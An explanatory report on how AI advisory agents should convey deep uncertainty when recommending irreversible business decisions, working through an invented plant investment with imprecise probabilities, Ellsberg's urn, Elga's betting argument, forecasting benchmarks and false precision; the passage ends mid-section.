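# How AI agents advising on irreversible business decisions should represent deep uncertainty

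## The decisions, the advisers and a worked example

An AI adviser is a language-model agent that researches a decision and recommends a course of action, leaving the decision to people. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. It becomes an agent when its developers let it work through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, spreadsheets and code. Companies and governments now ask these agents questions they used to ask consultants, bankers and their own planning staff, and some of those questions are about decisions that are hard to reverse.

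Amazon calls a decision that is difficult or impossible to reverse a "one-way door" and treats it methodically, while teams can move quickly through a "two-way door", which is easy to reverse. The consultancy Deloitte holds this practice up as an example to other companies. Building a chemical plant is a one-way door because few other firms would want to buy the concrete and pipework. A merger is another, because the two firms combine their staff, computer systems and contracts, and separating them again can take years. A firm that leaves a market gives up its customers and sometimes its licence, and may find a competitor in its place if it tries to return. When a government promises to support one energy technology for twenty years, others invest because of that promise, so a reversal costs them money too.

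Irreversible decisions are also hard to learn from. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, describe strategic decisions as high in stakes, ambiguous and novel, with late, noisy feedback. A bank that approves ten thousand loans a month soon finds out whether its approvals were good, but a company that builds one plant has to wait several years and even then may struggle to tell bad reasoning from bad luck.

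### How an adviser arrives at a recommendation

Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to build *BankerToolBench*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that recreates junior bankers' work in detail. It has 100 assignments of the kind that senior bankers give to junior ones, and 62% of them concern mergers and acquisitions. The agent receives a request worded roughly as a senior banker would word it, and the documents a banker would find in the data room, the store of files that the parties to a deal share. It can query a market-data service for share prices and analysts' estimates, and a US government database for company filings. It uses this information to build a valuation in a spreadsheet, or the slides and memos that present one. Human bankers needed five hours on average for one assignment, and up to 21.

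The agent reaches a recommendation in four steps, and each can go wrong in its own way. First, it gathers evidence. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a test of agents on company decisions, lists extracting evidence from documents among the skills an agent should have before it decides anything. If the agent misreads thousands as millions here, the error carries into every later step. Next, it builds estimates, filling gaps in the evidence with assumptions about, say, sales growth or the price of energy in year five. It then runs the same assumptions through each option and compares the results. Last, it writes the recommendation. Much of the doubt from the earlier steps can disappear at this stage, when the many assumptions in a spreadsheet are reduced to one figure in the first line of a memo.

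*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a chief executive must move capital between business units on the advice of finance, technology, operations and marketing officers. Each officer states a preferred allocation, a short rationale, the main risk and a condition under which they would oppose the plan. The last item is useful because it tells the chief executive what would change the advice, but the format has no field for how sure the officer is. Many of the scenarios accept several different answers, as real strategy questions do, and the scoring checks whether a plan falls within acceptable ranges. All five models tested scored highest on producing a plan that obeyed the firm's constraints and lowest on matching the plan's boldness to the firm's situation. The models were small or old, and each ran only once on 13 scenarios, so the result is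 weak evidence about current agents. It is consistent with the suspicion that a well-formed plan is easier to produce than a sound judgment of how far to commit.

Published scores for such work go out of date quickly. In the tests by Lau and colleagues, the best model, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the grading criteria, and bankers rated none of the models' files as ready to send. *APEX-Agents* (2026), with tasks from banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, reported a top score of 22.7% on the consulting tasks. Both results are for models from early 2026 or before, which newer models have since replaced.

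The bankers judged only the file, not how the deal turned out, and newer models do not remove that limit. An experiment by Csaszar and colleagues has the same limit. They took ten business plans from applicants to a European startup accelerator and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each. Investors showed at least as much interest in the machine-written plans as in those of the entrepreneurs whom the accelerator had admitted. But that interest reflects the investors' opinion of a plan, and they can think well of a plan even when the confidence in it has no basis.

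### Advice is not action

Some agents do more than recommend. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents run the finances of a simulated company themselves. They close the books, raise funds and try to keep the company alive. The company survived in 80% of the most successful model's runs and in all of the human experts' runs. An agent like this needs limits, such as spending caps and a person's approval for large payments. An AI adviser affects the world only through the people who read its recommendation, so the safeguards have to lie in what it writes and how those people use it.

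The distinction between advising and deciding weakens if the reader approves whatever the agent recommends. SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025) reported that, of 300 top executives surveyed at large US companies, 44% would override a planned decision because of AI insights. It also found that 38% would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf, which goes beyond advice. SAP paid for the survey and sells data and AI software to such companies, so the figures deserve some caution.

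### How far executives rely on the advice

In its 2026 survey of business leaders, Deloitte found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers at companies with at least 100 employees. In that survey, 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees who manage nobody (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*).

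The details of the method matter for reading these numbers:

- Everyone in the sample already used AI at work. The survey therefore cannot speak for executives who avoid it, and who presumably trust it less.
- "Executive" covers vice presidents, owners and founders as well as the most senior officers. There were 503 of them, beside 1,547 managers and 2,952 other employees.
- Even in a perfectly random sample, chance could move the executives' figure by about four percentage points either way. The small difference between executives and managers means nothing; the difference between either group and the other employees is far too large for chance to explain.

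The wording of the question is less certain. Peck's article gives it as trusting AI "more than their own judgment", and Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, adds "on work decisions". Neither article prints the full question. Work decisions range from phrasing an email to approving a merger, and a sensible person could trust AI on the email but ignore it on the merger. The published figures don't separate out decisions that are hard to reverse.

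Another survey from the same month shows how much results can depend on a question's wording. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of more than 1,000 US workers rely first on human judgment, whether their own, a coworker's or a manager's. The sponsor was Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing résumés. Its result need not contradict Charter's, because it concerns where people turn first, and someone may ask a colleague first and still think the AI more reliable. Resume Now's sample also covered employed people in general, while Charter's covered AI users.

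In Charter's survey, senior leaders were more than twice as likely as workers to favour AI over a knowledgeable colleague, according to International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026). Batchelder reports that 81% of executives say they always or usually verify AI output before using it, against 71% of workers. Yet executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output that they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, attributes this to pressure to answer quickly and less fear of losing their jobs over a mistake. He gives the example of a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on it, although she knows the context and spent weeks on the work.

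These survey answers are self-reported, and as Peck points out, the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI advice on consequential decisions. Experiments on managers who use AI come closer to measuring that, and this report discusses them with the wording of advice. For now, the survey supports the modest claim that an AI adviser's recommendation will often reach someone inclined to believe it, so an unfounded number in it may well go unchallenged.

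### Four basic concepts

The rest of the subject needs a little vocabulary from statistics and finance.

A **probability** is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is. If a supplier delivered late on 12 of its last 60 orders, a buyer might put the probability that the next order will be late at 0.2. That estimate is based on a record of similar cases. For an event with no such record, a probability can only express a degree of belief, and its quality depends on the reasons for that belief.

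The **expected value** of a choice is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. For two possible results A and B, where A has probability p, the formula is:

expected value = p × A + (1 − p) × B

A bid with a one-in-four chance of earning $8m, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $2m, although the bidder will receive either $8m or nothing. The average over many such bids comes close to $2m, so a firm that bids every week has good reason to use expected value, while a firm that bids only once has less reason to.

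**Discounting** converts future money into its value today. A later payment is worth less than an equal payment now, because money received now can earn a return. The amount is divided by (1 + r) once for each year of delay, where r is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of 10%, $110m due in a year is worth $100m today.

**Calibration** is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so the success or failure of one plant cannot show whether 70% was the right probability to give it. This is a large part of why advice on rare, irreversible decisions is hard to check.

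### The plant

The examples from here on all use the same invented decision and the same numbers. A firm is deciding whether to build a plant for a new product. It cannot recover any of the construction cost afterwards, and the plant's worth depends on whether demand turns out strong or weak. "Worth" means the value, at the time of building, of everything the plant will earn, before subtracting the construction cost.

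| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the plant, none of it recoverable | $400m |
| Worth of the plant under strong demand | $900m |
| Worth of the plant under weak demand | $150m |
| Discount rate | 10% a year |
| Waiting one year | Reveals demand, but a rival may take the market meanwhile |
| Running a pilot | Costs $30m, reveals demand and keeps the rival out |
| Probability of strong demand | Not given |
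| Probability that the rival takes the market | Not given |

The firm can build now, wait a year, run the pilot or drop the project. In real cases, demand has more than two possible levels, and the $900m and $150m would be estimates open to dispute. The example holds them fixed so that the uncertainty is confined to the two blank entries.

Suppose the firm's managers ask an AI adviser whether to build. The adviser can collect the costs, check the two valuations and compare the options. If it had a sound probability of strong demand, it could also calculate the expected value of building at once. But the product is new, some comparable launches met strong demand while others didn't, and the firm's sales and finance staff disagree about which of those launches resemble this one. Specialists call this deep uncertainty. The adviser could still give a number, such as 60%, and the managers would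 probably find the memo easier to use. What should it say if it cannot defend a probability of strong demand?

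## When no single probability is defensible

The plant's managers need the distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) between "risk", where people can measure the chances, and "uncertainty", where they cannot. An insurer with records of thousands of warehouse fires faces risk when it covers one more warehouse, while a firm that launches the first product of its kind faces uncertainty because it has no such record. In the same year, John Maynard Keynes argued that practical judgment cannot put a number on the probability of every argument (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

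### What deep uncertainty means

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave the definition that later work on such decisions builds on. They wrote it at RAND, a policy research organisation, for choices whose effects last for decades. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

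1. the model, meaning which forces shape the outcome and how they affect one another;
2. the probabilities of the key variables in that model;
3. the value of the possible outcomes.

Disagreement is enough to make a firm deeply uncertain, even if the sales staff feel sure that demand will be strong and the finance staff feel equally sure that it won't. The plant example leaves only the second point unsettled, because it fixes the two valuations. In a real firm, the founder might care about a foothold in the new market while the lenders care only about cash, and a better estimate of the probability of strong demand would not settle that disagreement.

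Knight's two categories also leave no room for cases in between. *Defining uncertainty* (2003), by Warren Walker and colleagues, defines uncertainty more broadly, as any departure from the unreachable ideal of complete, deterministic knowledge of a system. Its framework includes the level of uncertainty, which is how far someone's knowledge falls short of that ideal. Walker, Vincent Marchau and Darren Swanson later numbered the levels, and *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021) summarises their scheme. At Level 2, analysts can list the possibilities and estimate a probability for each. At Level 3, they can describe several futures and what would happen in each, but without estimating probabilities. At Level 4, they know only that something crucial is unknown. A later version has five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance.

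The plant belongs at Level 3. If the managers also feared a future regulation but had no idea what it might contain, that part of the problem would be at Level 4. When people disagree about the level, under the scheme they assume the deepest one proposed until evidence persuades its proponents otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a number. A stubborn colleague could abuse the rule to block every estimate, so an adviser should ask both sides for reasons.

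Several other conditions look like deep uncertainty in a memo but call for a different response:

| Condition | Example from the plant | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Over many orders, one steel delivery in five has come late | Use the frequency |
| Ignorance that a search could cure | The builder's quotation is in the data room, unread | Read it |
| Ambiguity in the client's question | "Should we build?" may mean this year or ever | Ask the managers |
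| The model's doubt about its own answer | The adviser may have misread thousands as millions | Check the file again |
| Deep uncertainty | Staff cannot agree which past launches resemble this one | Give the range and say what would narrow it |

Whether more research could resolve the uncertainty depends partly on the budget. The $30m pilot would reveal demand, so demand is deeply uncertain only relative to what the adviser can find out before it writes. An adviser that reports deep uncertainty after only three searches has stopped too early.

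A model's doubt about its own answer is easy to confuse with deep uncertainty because software can measure it. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and developers can use those probabilities to measure a kind of confidence. But the model could be nearly certain of the sentence "nobody knows whether demand will be strong" and unsure of a sales figure that anyone could look up.

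### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment that shows what is at stake in using a single probability. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and its colour decides which of four equal bets win:

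| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | wins | loses | loses |
| II | loses | wins | loses |
| III | wins | loses | wins |
| IV | loses | wins | wins |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II because they know that a third of the marbles are red and know much less about how many are blue. Many of the same people prefer bet IV to bet III because exactly two thirds of the marbles are blue or yellow. Suppose such a person assigned single probabilities r, b and y to the three colours and always chose the bet with the higher expected value. Preferring I to II would require r > b, but preferring IV to III would require b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no probabilities satisfy both conditions.

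This pattern is a mistake under the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. His sure-thing principle is that an outcome on which two bets pay the same should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same on yellow, and so do bets III and IV. Without the yellow column, III is identical to I and IV is identical to II, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

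The preferences make sense, however, if the person gives blue a range of probabilities, from 0 to 2/3. Bet I wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, while bet II might have no chance of winning. Bet IV always wins with probability 2/3, while bet III's chance could be as low as 1/3. A cautious person who compares the lowest probabilities of winning picks bets I and IV.

Many experiments have found this pattern, though some suggest it is rarer than people usually assume. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a rival explanation, which is that people suspect whoever offers the bet can rig the odds. That suspicion is often sensible in business, where the party offering a deal tends to know more about it. So the urn gives a coherent way to represent caution about unknown odds, but it doesn't prove the caution is rational.

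### A set of probabilities for the plant

A set of probabilities replaces a single probability assignment with all the assignments that the evidence leaves open. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any assignment in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If demand must be either strong or weak, and strong demand has an upper probability of 0.9, then weak demand has a lower probability of 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately.

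Suppose the finance staff's list of comparable launches implies a probability of 0.3 for strong demand, the sales staff's list implies 0.9, and other defensible lists fall in between. The set then runs from 0.3 to 0.9. If p is the probability of strong demand, the expected net value of building now, in millions of dollars, is:

900p + 150(1 − p) − 400 = 750p − 250

At p = 0.3 the firm expects to lose $25m, and at p = 0.9 it expects to gain $425m. Building breaks even at p = 1/3, which lies inside the range, so the evidence does not even establish whether building now is better than dropping the project. A memo that gave the probability as 60% would report an expected gain of $200m and omit the possible loss.

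Most of the range lies above one third, but this does not show that building is probably right. That inference treats every value between 0.3 and 0.9 as equally likely, which is another probability judgment without evidence.

Averaging the two departments' figures also gives 0.6, a number that neither department believes. Averaging can even imply a connection between events that everyone considers unrelated, as a calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. In business terms, suppose a firm plans launches in two countries, and everyone agrees that success in one would not change the chance of success in the other. Finance gives each launch a 1/3 chance of success, and sales gives each 2/3. Finance therefore puts the chance that both succeed at 1/9 and sales puts it at 4/9, which averages to 5/18, or about 0.28. But the average chance for each launch is 1/2, so if the launches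 were unconnected, the chance that both succeed would be 0.25. The averaged figures therefore imply that the launches are connected, which both departments reject.

### The argument for refusing a single number

The case that an AI adviser should sometimes decline to give one probability has three premises:

1. Evidence sometimes fits many probabilities and gives no reason to pick one of them.
2. Nobody should state more confidence than the evidence supports.
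3. A lone number hides the state of the evidence from the client.

Critics have attacked the first two directly, and there is a partial answer to the third.

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against imprecise probabilities, but one of its examples illustrates the first premise, that evidence sometimes supports no single probability. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no statistics on such bags, and 18%, 54% and 91% all look arbitrary as estimates of the chance that the next object will be toothpaste. Keynes's examples, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, are closer to what a board has to consider.

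Combining precise probabilities can also produce a range. Suppose the plant needs both an operating permit and a supply contract. The probability of getting the permit is 0.8, the probability of getting the contract is 0.7, and nobody knows how the two are related. The probability of getting both is at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 and at most 0.7. An adviser that multiplies the figures and reports 0.56 has assumed that the permit and the contract are independent, and the client may never learn this.

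Defenders of single probabilities have long treated all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them, but the result can depend on the choice of units. Suppose the adviser knows only that the plant will take between one and four years to sell out its capacity. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, the chance of selling out within two years is 1/3. But the adviser could also describe the same range as a speed, between a quarter of capacity and all of it per year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is 2/3. The philosopher Jake Chandler raised the general problem, and a set of probabilities avoids it by leaving both answers open.

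Savage's betting argument also challenges the premise that no single probability is defensible. Managers must eventually choose, whatever the evidence. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain conditions behaves as though they had a single probability for each event and maximised expected utility, which allows for attitudes to risk. On this view, the evidence doesn't have to settle the probability, because we can infer it from the odds at which a person would bet.

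One of Savage's conditions is that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects that people can also be undecided, which is different from finding two options equally good. A manager who is exactly indifferent between building and dropping the plant should build if the contractor takes $1m off the price. A manager who is undecided because the expected result could be anything from −$25m to +$425m will still be undecided when the discount shifts that range to −$24m to +$426m. James Joyce, another philosopher, adds that choices alone cannot show when a person's behaviour reveals what they want. Having to choose doesn't supply the missing evidence, and the first premise holds for cases like the plant.

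### Elga's two bets

The second premise has strong intuitive support. Suppose one coin came up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another has never been tossed. A single probability for heads would be 0.5 for both. Joyce argues that beliefs about the coins should reflect the difference in evidence, with a probability of exactly 0.5 for the first and a range from 0 to 1 for the second. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of sets of probabilities, thought that on some evidence any exact judgment would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley also held that scarce evidence calls for imprecise probabilities.

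Elga replies that people who reason this way can pass up free money. Applied to the plant, the example offers a person two bets on strong demand, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if demand is strong and wins $15 if it is weak.
- Bet B wins $15 if demand is strong and loses $10 if it is weak.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain. A person with a single probability always accepts at least one of them, because bet A is attractive below 0.6 and bet B is attractive above 0.4. With a range from 0.3 to 0.9, each bet has a positive expected value for some probabilities in the range and a negative one for others. Many proposed rules for choosing with sets of probabilities, including Levi's and Walley's, therefore allow the person to reject A and then reject B. Elga calls this irrational, because the person knew about both bets in advance and could have gained $5 without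 risk.

Three stricter rules might prevent this, but each faces an objection. The first is to act on the midpoint of the range, here 0.6, which would make a ticket that pays $100 if demand is strong worth exactly $60. Elga answers that evidence too poor to justify a probability of exactly 60% is also too poor to justify a price of exactly $60. The second is to narrow the range after each choice, so that someone who rejects bet A must from then on regard strong demand as likely. But rejecting a bet provides no evidence about demand. Under the third, refusing both bets is unreasonable, although neither refusal is unreasonable by itself. Elga objects that whether it is reasonable to refuse bet B would then depend on an earlier refusal that no longer affects the money at stake.

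Levi accepted the consequence that Elga finds absurd. In his view, a rational person need not use the same member of the set for two separate choices. Others deny that the consequence follows. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with sets of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's case. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

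A person following that rule can avoid the trap by thinking ahead. Over the range from 0.3 to 0.9, the lowest expected value of bet A alone is −$7.50, and that of bet B alone is −$2.50. Someone who has rejected A will therefore reject B too and end with nothing, while someone who has accepted A will also accept B, because adding B replaces a lowest expected value of −$7.50 with a certain $5. A person who foresees both outcomes will accept A to get the $5. Elga's complaint about exact prices still applies to some extent, because the rule sets a maximum price of exactly $30 for the $100 ticket.

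Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but it matters less for an adviser than it first appears. Elga's conclusion is about the private beliefs of a perfectly rational agent who has to bet, and Elga says explicitly that several exact probabilities may be permissible on the same evidence. Two perfectly rational advisers could therefore study the same launches and report 0.4 and 0.8. The managers are placing the $400m bet, so whichever number they are given, they need to know that the other was just as reasonable.

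### Dilation

Sets of probabilities are also awkward because new information can widen the range of probabilities, whatever that information turns out to be. Theorists call this dilation.

Suppose that someone who knows the level of demand tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports only whether it "matched" demand, meaning heads with strong demand or tails with weak demand. For any probability p of strong demand, the chance of a match is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. The chance of heads given a match is 0.5p divided by 0.5, which is p. After hearing "match", a listener whose probabilities for strong demand range from 0.3 to 0.9 must therefore give heads the same range. After hearing "no match", the range for heads is 0.1 to 0.7. The listener knew in advance that either report would replace the exact probability of 0.5 for heads with a wide range, and learned nothing about demand.

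Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines two ways to avoid dilation, by changing the rule for updating a set of probabilities or by excluding the sets that cause it. The wider range can also be defended as correct, because the report has tied a well-understood coin to a poorly understood market. Similarly, an adviser might have a firm estimate of a supplier's reliability and then discover that the supplier's survival depends on demand for the new product. The adviser's range for the supplier should widen, and the memo should explain why. Dilation is not a reason to reject the pilot, because the pilot reveals demand itself and so removes the range.

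### What a lone number hides

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt in words, notes that numbers can imply precision even though speakers often round them. It finds that vaguer wording can be an advantage when precise probabilities are unavailable. A manager who reads "60%" cannot tell whether it comes from sixty successes in a hundred similar launches or from a compromise between two departments.

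Supporters of single probabilities can answer that an adviser could also report how much new evidence would change the number, which philosophers call its resilience. One more toss would barely change the estimate for the well-tested coin but would greatly change the estimate for the untested one. This is a good answer for advice, because "About 60%, but the next two comparable launches could move it to 40% or 80%" gives the managers much of what they need. But supporters who give this answer concede that 60% alone was not enough.

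Ranges can mislead as well. The adviser may have no better defence of the lower value, such as why it is 0.3 and not 0.28, than it had of the single number. Elga mentions a suggestion that the ends of the interval should also be vague. The width of a range is an unreliable sign of how much evidence there is, because two equally trustworthy experts who contradict each other produce a wide range, and so does having no evidence. An adviser should therefore say where each end comes from, which in this case means saying which launches finance counted and which ones sales counted.

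An adviser with a good record of similar cases should give a single probability. If the evidence leaves open a range that crosses the break-even point, an adviser that gave a single probability would be making the client's decision without a reason. If the whole range falls on one side, the adviser can firmly recommend a course and still report the range. For example, if both departments' figures had been above 0.5, building now would have beaten dropping the project under either figure.

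### Will better forecasts remove the problem?

Deep uncertainty about the plant may shrink with time, because AI systems are getting better at turning evidence into forecasts. The main measure of this progress is ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

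The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these results rules out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either, since a test on too few questions can miss a real difference.

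Half of the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. In a preliminary ranking on these questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The other half come from public forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on this second half, which no AI system had done before.

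The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that the ranking could shift as more questions resolve. It last collected superforecasts in 2024, and the statistical method that adjusts for the gap since then grows less reliable with time. The margins of error also overlap so much that the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

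*Not So Fast*, published later in July by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the humans in the comparison had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. In practice they work in teams, which an earlier randomised trial found to be more accurate than individuals. The company also complained that many market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the problems decision-makers bring to it, and it suspected that some AI systems mostly repeat market prices. Each market question comes with a price from ten days before the deadline, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

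The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined this suspicion in *The Copier Line*, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because it uses the price on the day of the deadline, which was more accurate than the older price they saw. Someone who submitted that older price would score about 70.9 on the benchmark's index. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than that and Cassi's system 5.67 points higher, so both probably improved on the older price, though not by much.

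For the plant, the most telling result in Dominus is that ForecastBench's own baseline models forecast much worse without a market price. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, when answering 50% to every question would score 50. These models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so the best systems presumably lose less. But no market quotes a price on demand for the firm's new product, so an AI adviser would have to forecast without one. Half of the market questions were also nearly settled already, with prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

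AI systems now forecast about as well as excellent human forecasters on questions of this kind. That skill may not carry over to a long-term commitment such as the plant, for several reasons.

First, feedback on irreversible decisions is slow. A developer can tune a forecasting system on hundreds of questions that resolve within weeks or months, but not on decisions to build plants, so the system could be well calibrated on next month's inflation and badly calibrated on demand in year five without anyone noticing. The conditions behind the forecast can also change over the life of the plant. Lempert and colleagues point out that people living in the long-term future will help to shape it by their own decisions. The rival's response to the new plant is one such decision, and it may depend on what the firm does next. Finally, disputes over how to model the market or what the firm should value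 lack the agreed wording and the agreed way of settling the answer that benchmark questions have.

Better forecasting can still help a good deal. If an AI system had a strong record on product launches and both departments trusted it, they might agree on a probability range of 0.5 to 0.7. The expected value of building now would then lie between $125m and $275m, and the firm could at least rule out dropping the project. An adviser can also forecast short-term questions that bear on the long-term one, such as whether early customers will reorder within six months. The firm must handle the remaining uncertainty through its choice of action. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that relying on prediction can be counterproductive in such cases and recommends testing strategies against many plausible futures.

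### Language models that work with sets

Most language models have a single probability distribution over possible answers. That distribution may favour one answer because the evidence supports it, or only through an accident of training. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, try to separate the two cases. "Credal" comes from "credal set", the technical name for a set of probabilities.

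One method trains five small add-ons, called adapters, for a single language model, each with different settings and a different random resample of the same data. This produces five versions of the model, all compatible with the training data, and each gives its own probability to each candidate answer. The smallest of the five values becomes the answer's lower probability and the largest its upper probability. Other researchers average the five versions, but this loses information, because five versions that each give a different answer the highest probability can have the same average as five that all spread their probability across the answers in the same way.

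The model commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every other answer. Suppose the five versions give answer X a probability between 0.55 and 0.70, and answer Y between 0.20 and 0.35. Every version rates X as more likely, so the model returns X. If the ranges are instead 0.35 to 0.70 for X and 0.20 to 0.50 for Y, they overlap, so the model returns both answers. For questions without fixed options, the model first writes out candidate answers and groups those that mean the same. It then adds the probability of everything it did not write out to each group's upper value, which makes it commit to a single answer less often. The developers don't have to choose a confidence threshold.

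Manchingal and colleagues tested this on three models with seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to a single answer 73–91% of the time and were right in 89–98% of those cases. The sets they returned held 1.1 to 1.5 options on average. The result was clearest on open-ended questions about a passage of text, where the models committed on 31–48% of questions when given the right passage and on 4–8% when given a wrong one. An adviser that declines to commit when its documents don't support an answer would be valuable in a data room.

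The method's limits matter more for advice than for quizzes. It was tested only on short answers. Five versions are too few to represent every reasonable way of training the model, so the ranges tend to be too narrow. All five also share one underlying model and can share its errors. One model committed on 97% of harmful requests, always to a refusal, and on 38% of harmless ones. That is the right behaviour, but it confirms that commitment measures the model's agreement with itself, which is only part of what the managers need to know. For example, five versions trained on the same optimistic industry reports might all put the probability of strong demand at 0.8, while estimates from the firm's own staff range from 0.3 to 0.9.

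*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) instead ties the width of the set of probabilities to the amount of evidence. The system counts the training examples that resemble the case at hand, giving closer examples more weight. It then keeps every probability distribution within a certain distance of the best estimate. That distance is inversely proportional to the weighted count, so less relevant evidence produces a wider set. When the system chooses, it takes into account the least favorable distributions in the set. In tests on classification and trial-and-error learning, it avoided catastrophic decisions and lost little average performance.

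Nobody has shown that this method works for a language model writing a strategy memo, though its principle is close to the second premise of the argument for ranges, that a probability should be less exact when there is less relevant evidence. For the plant decision, it would count similar past launches. The system learns from its training data which cases resemble each other, but the sales and finance staff disagree about which launches resemble the new product. An adviser that used one measure of resemblance without saying so would again present a disputed judgment as a calculation.

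## False precision in estimates and forecasts

False precision means stating a number or range more exactly than the evidence supports. Enough digits can make a disputed judgment look like a measurement. Inaccuracy, by contrast, is the distance between a statement and the truth. A falsely precise figure can be accurate by luck, and a well-founded range will sometimes miss the true value. Anyone who knows the evidence can spot false precision as soon as they read an estimate, but the inaccuracy of an estimate about a plant may take years to emerge.

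An exact figure is appropriate when the evidence is exact. The plant's break-even probability is exactly 1/3 because it follows by arithmetic from the cost and the two valuations fixed in the example. A spreadsheet should also keep its decimals during a calculation, since rounding early adds errors. The opposite fault is to say less than the evidence supports, with a range too wide or wording too vague to use. If the builder had offered a fixed price of $400m, an adviser that wrote "somewhere between $200m and $800m" would be leaving out known information.

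The number of digits in a forecast is a poor guide to how uncertain the forecaster is. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found little evidence that US professional forecasters rounded their inflation and unemployment forecasts more when they felt less certain. Rounding doesn't fix false precision either, because a profit estimate of "about $130m" is hardly better than "$127.4m" if the evidence is equally consistent with a loss.

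### Three statements about the plant

Suppose the memo puts the plant's net present value (its worth today minus its cost) at $127.4m. The expected net value in millions of dollars is 750p − 250, where p is the probability of strong demand, so p would have to be 0.5032. Each percentage point of probability is worth $7.5m, so quoting the value to the nearest $0.1m implies that the adviser knows the probability to about a hundredth of a percentage point. But the evidence only narrows the probability to between 0.3 and 0.9, which puts the expected net value anywhere from −$25m to $425m.

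"$50m to $200m, 90% confident" is still falsely precise, although it looks more careful than a single figure. In the example, the firm gains $500m if demand is strong and loses $250m if it is weak, so this range for the expected value corresponds to probabilities of strong demand from 0.4 to 0.6. The evidence leaves open a range of probabilities three times as wide, and nothing in it supports the 90%. Most managers would read the dollar range as a forecast of what the firm will actually gain, which is more misleading because neither outcome falls within it.

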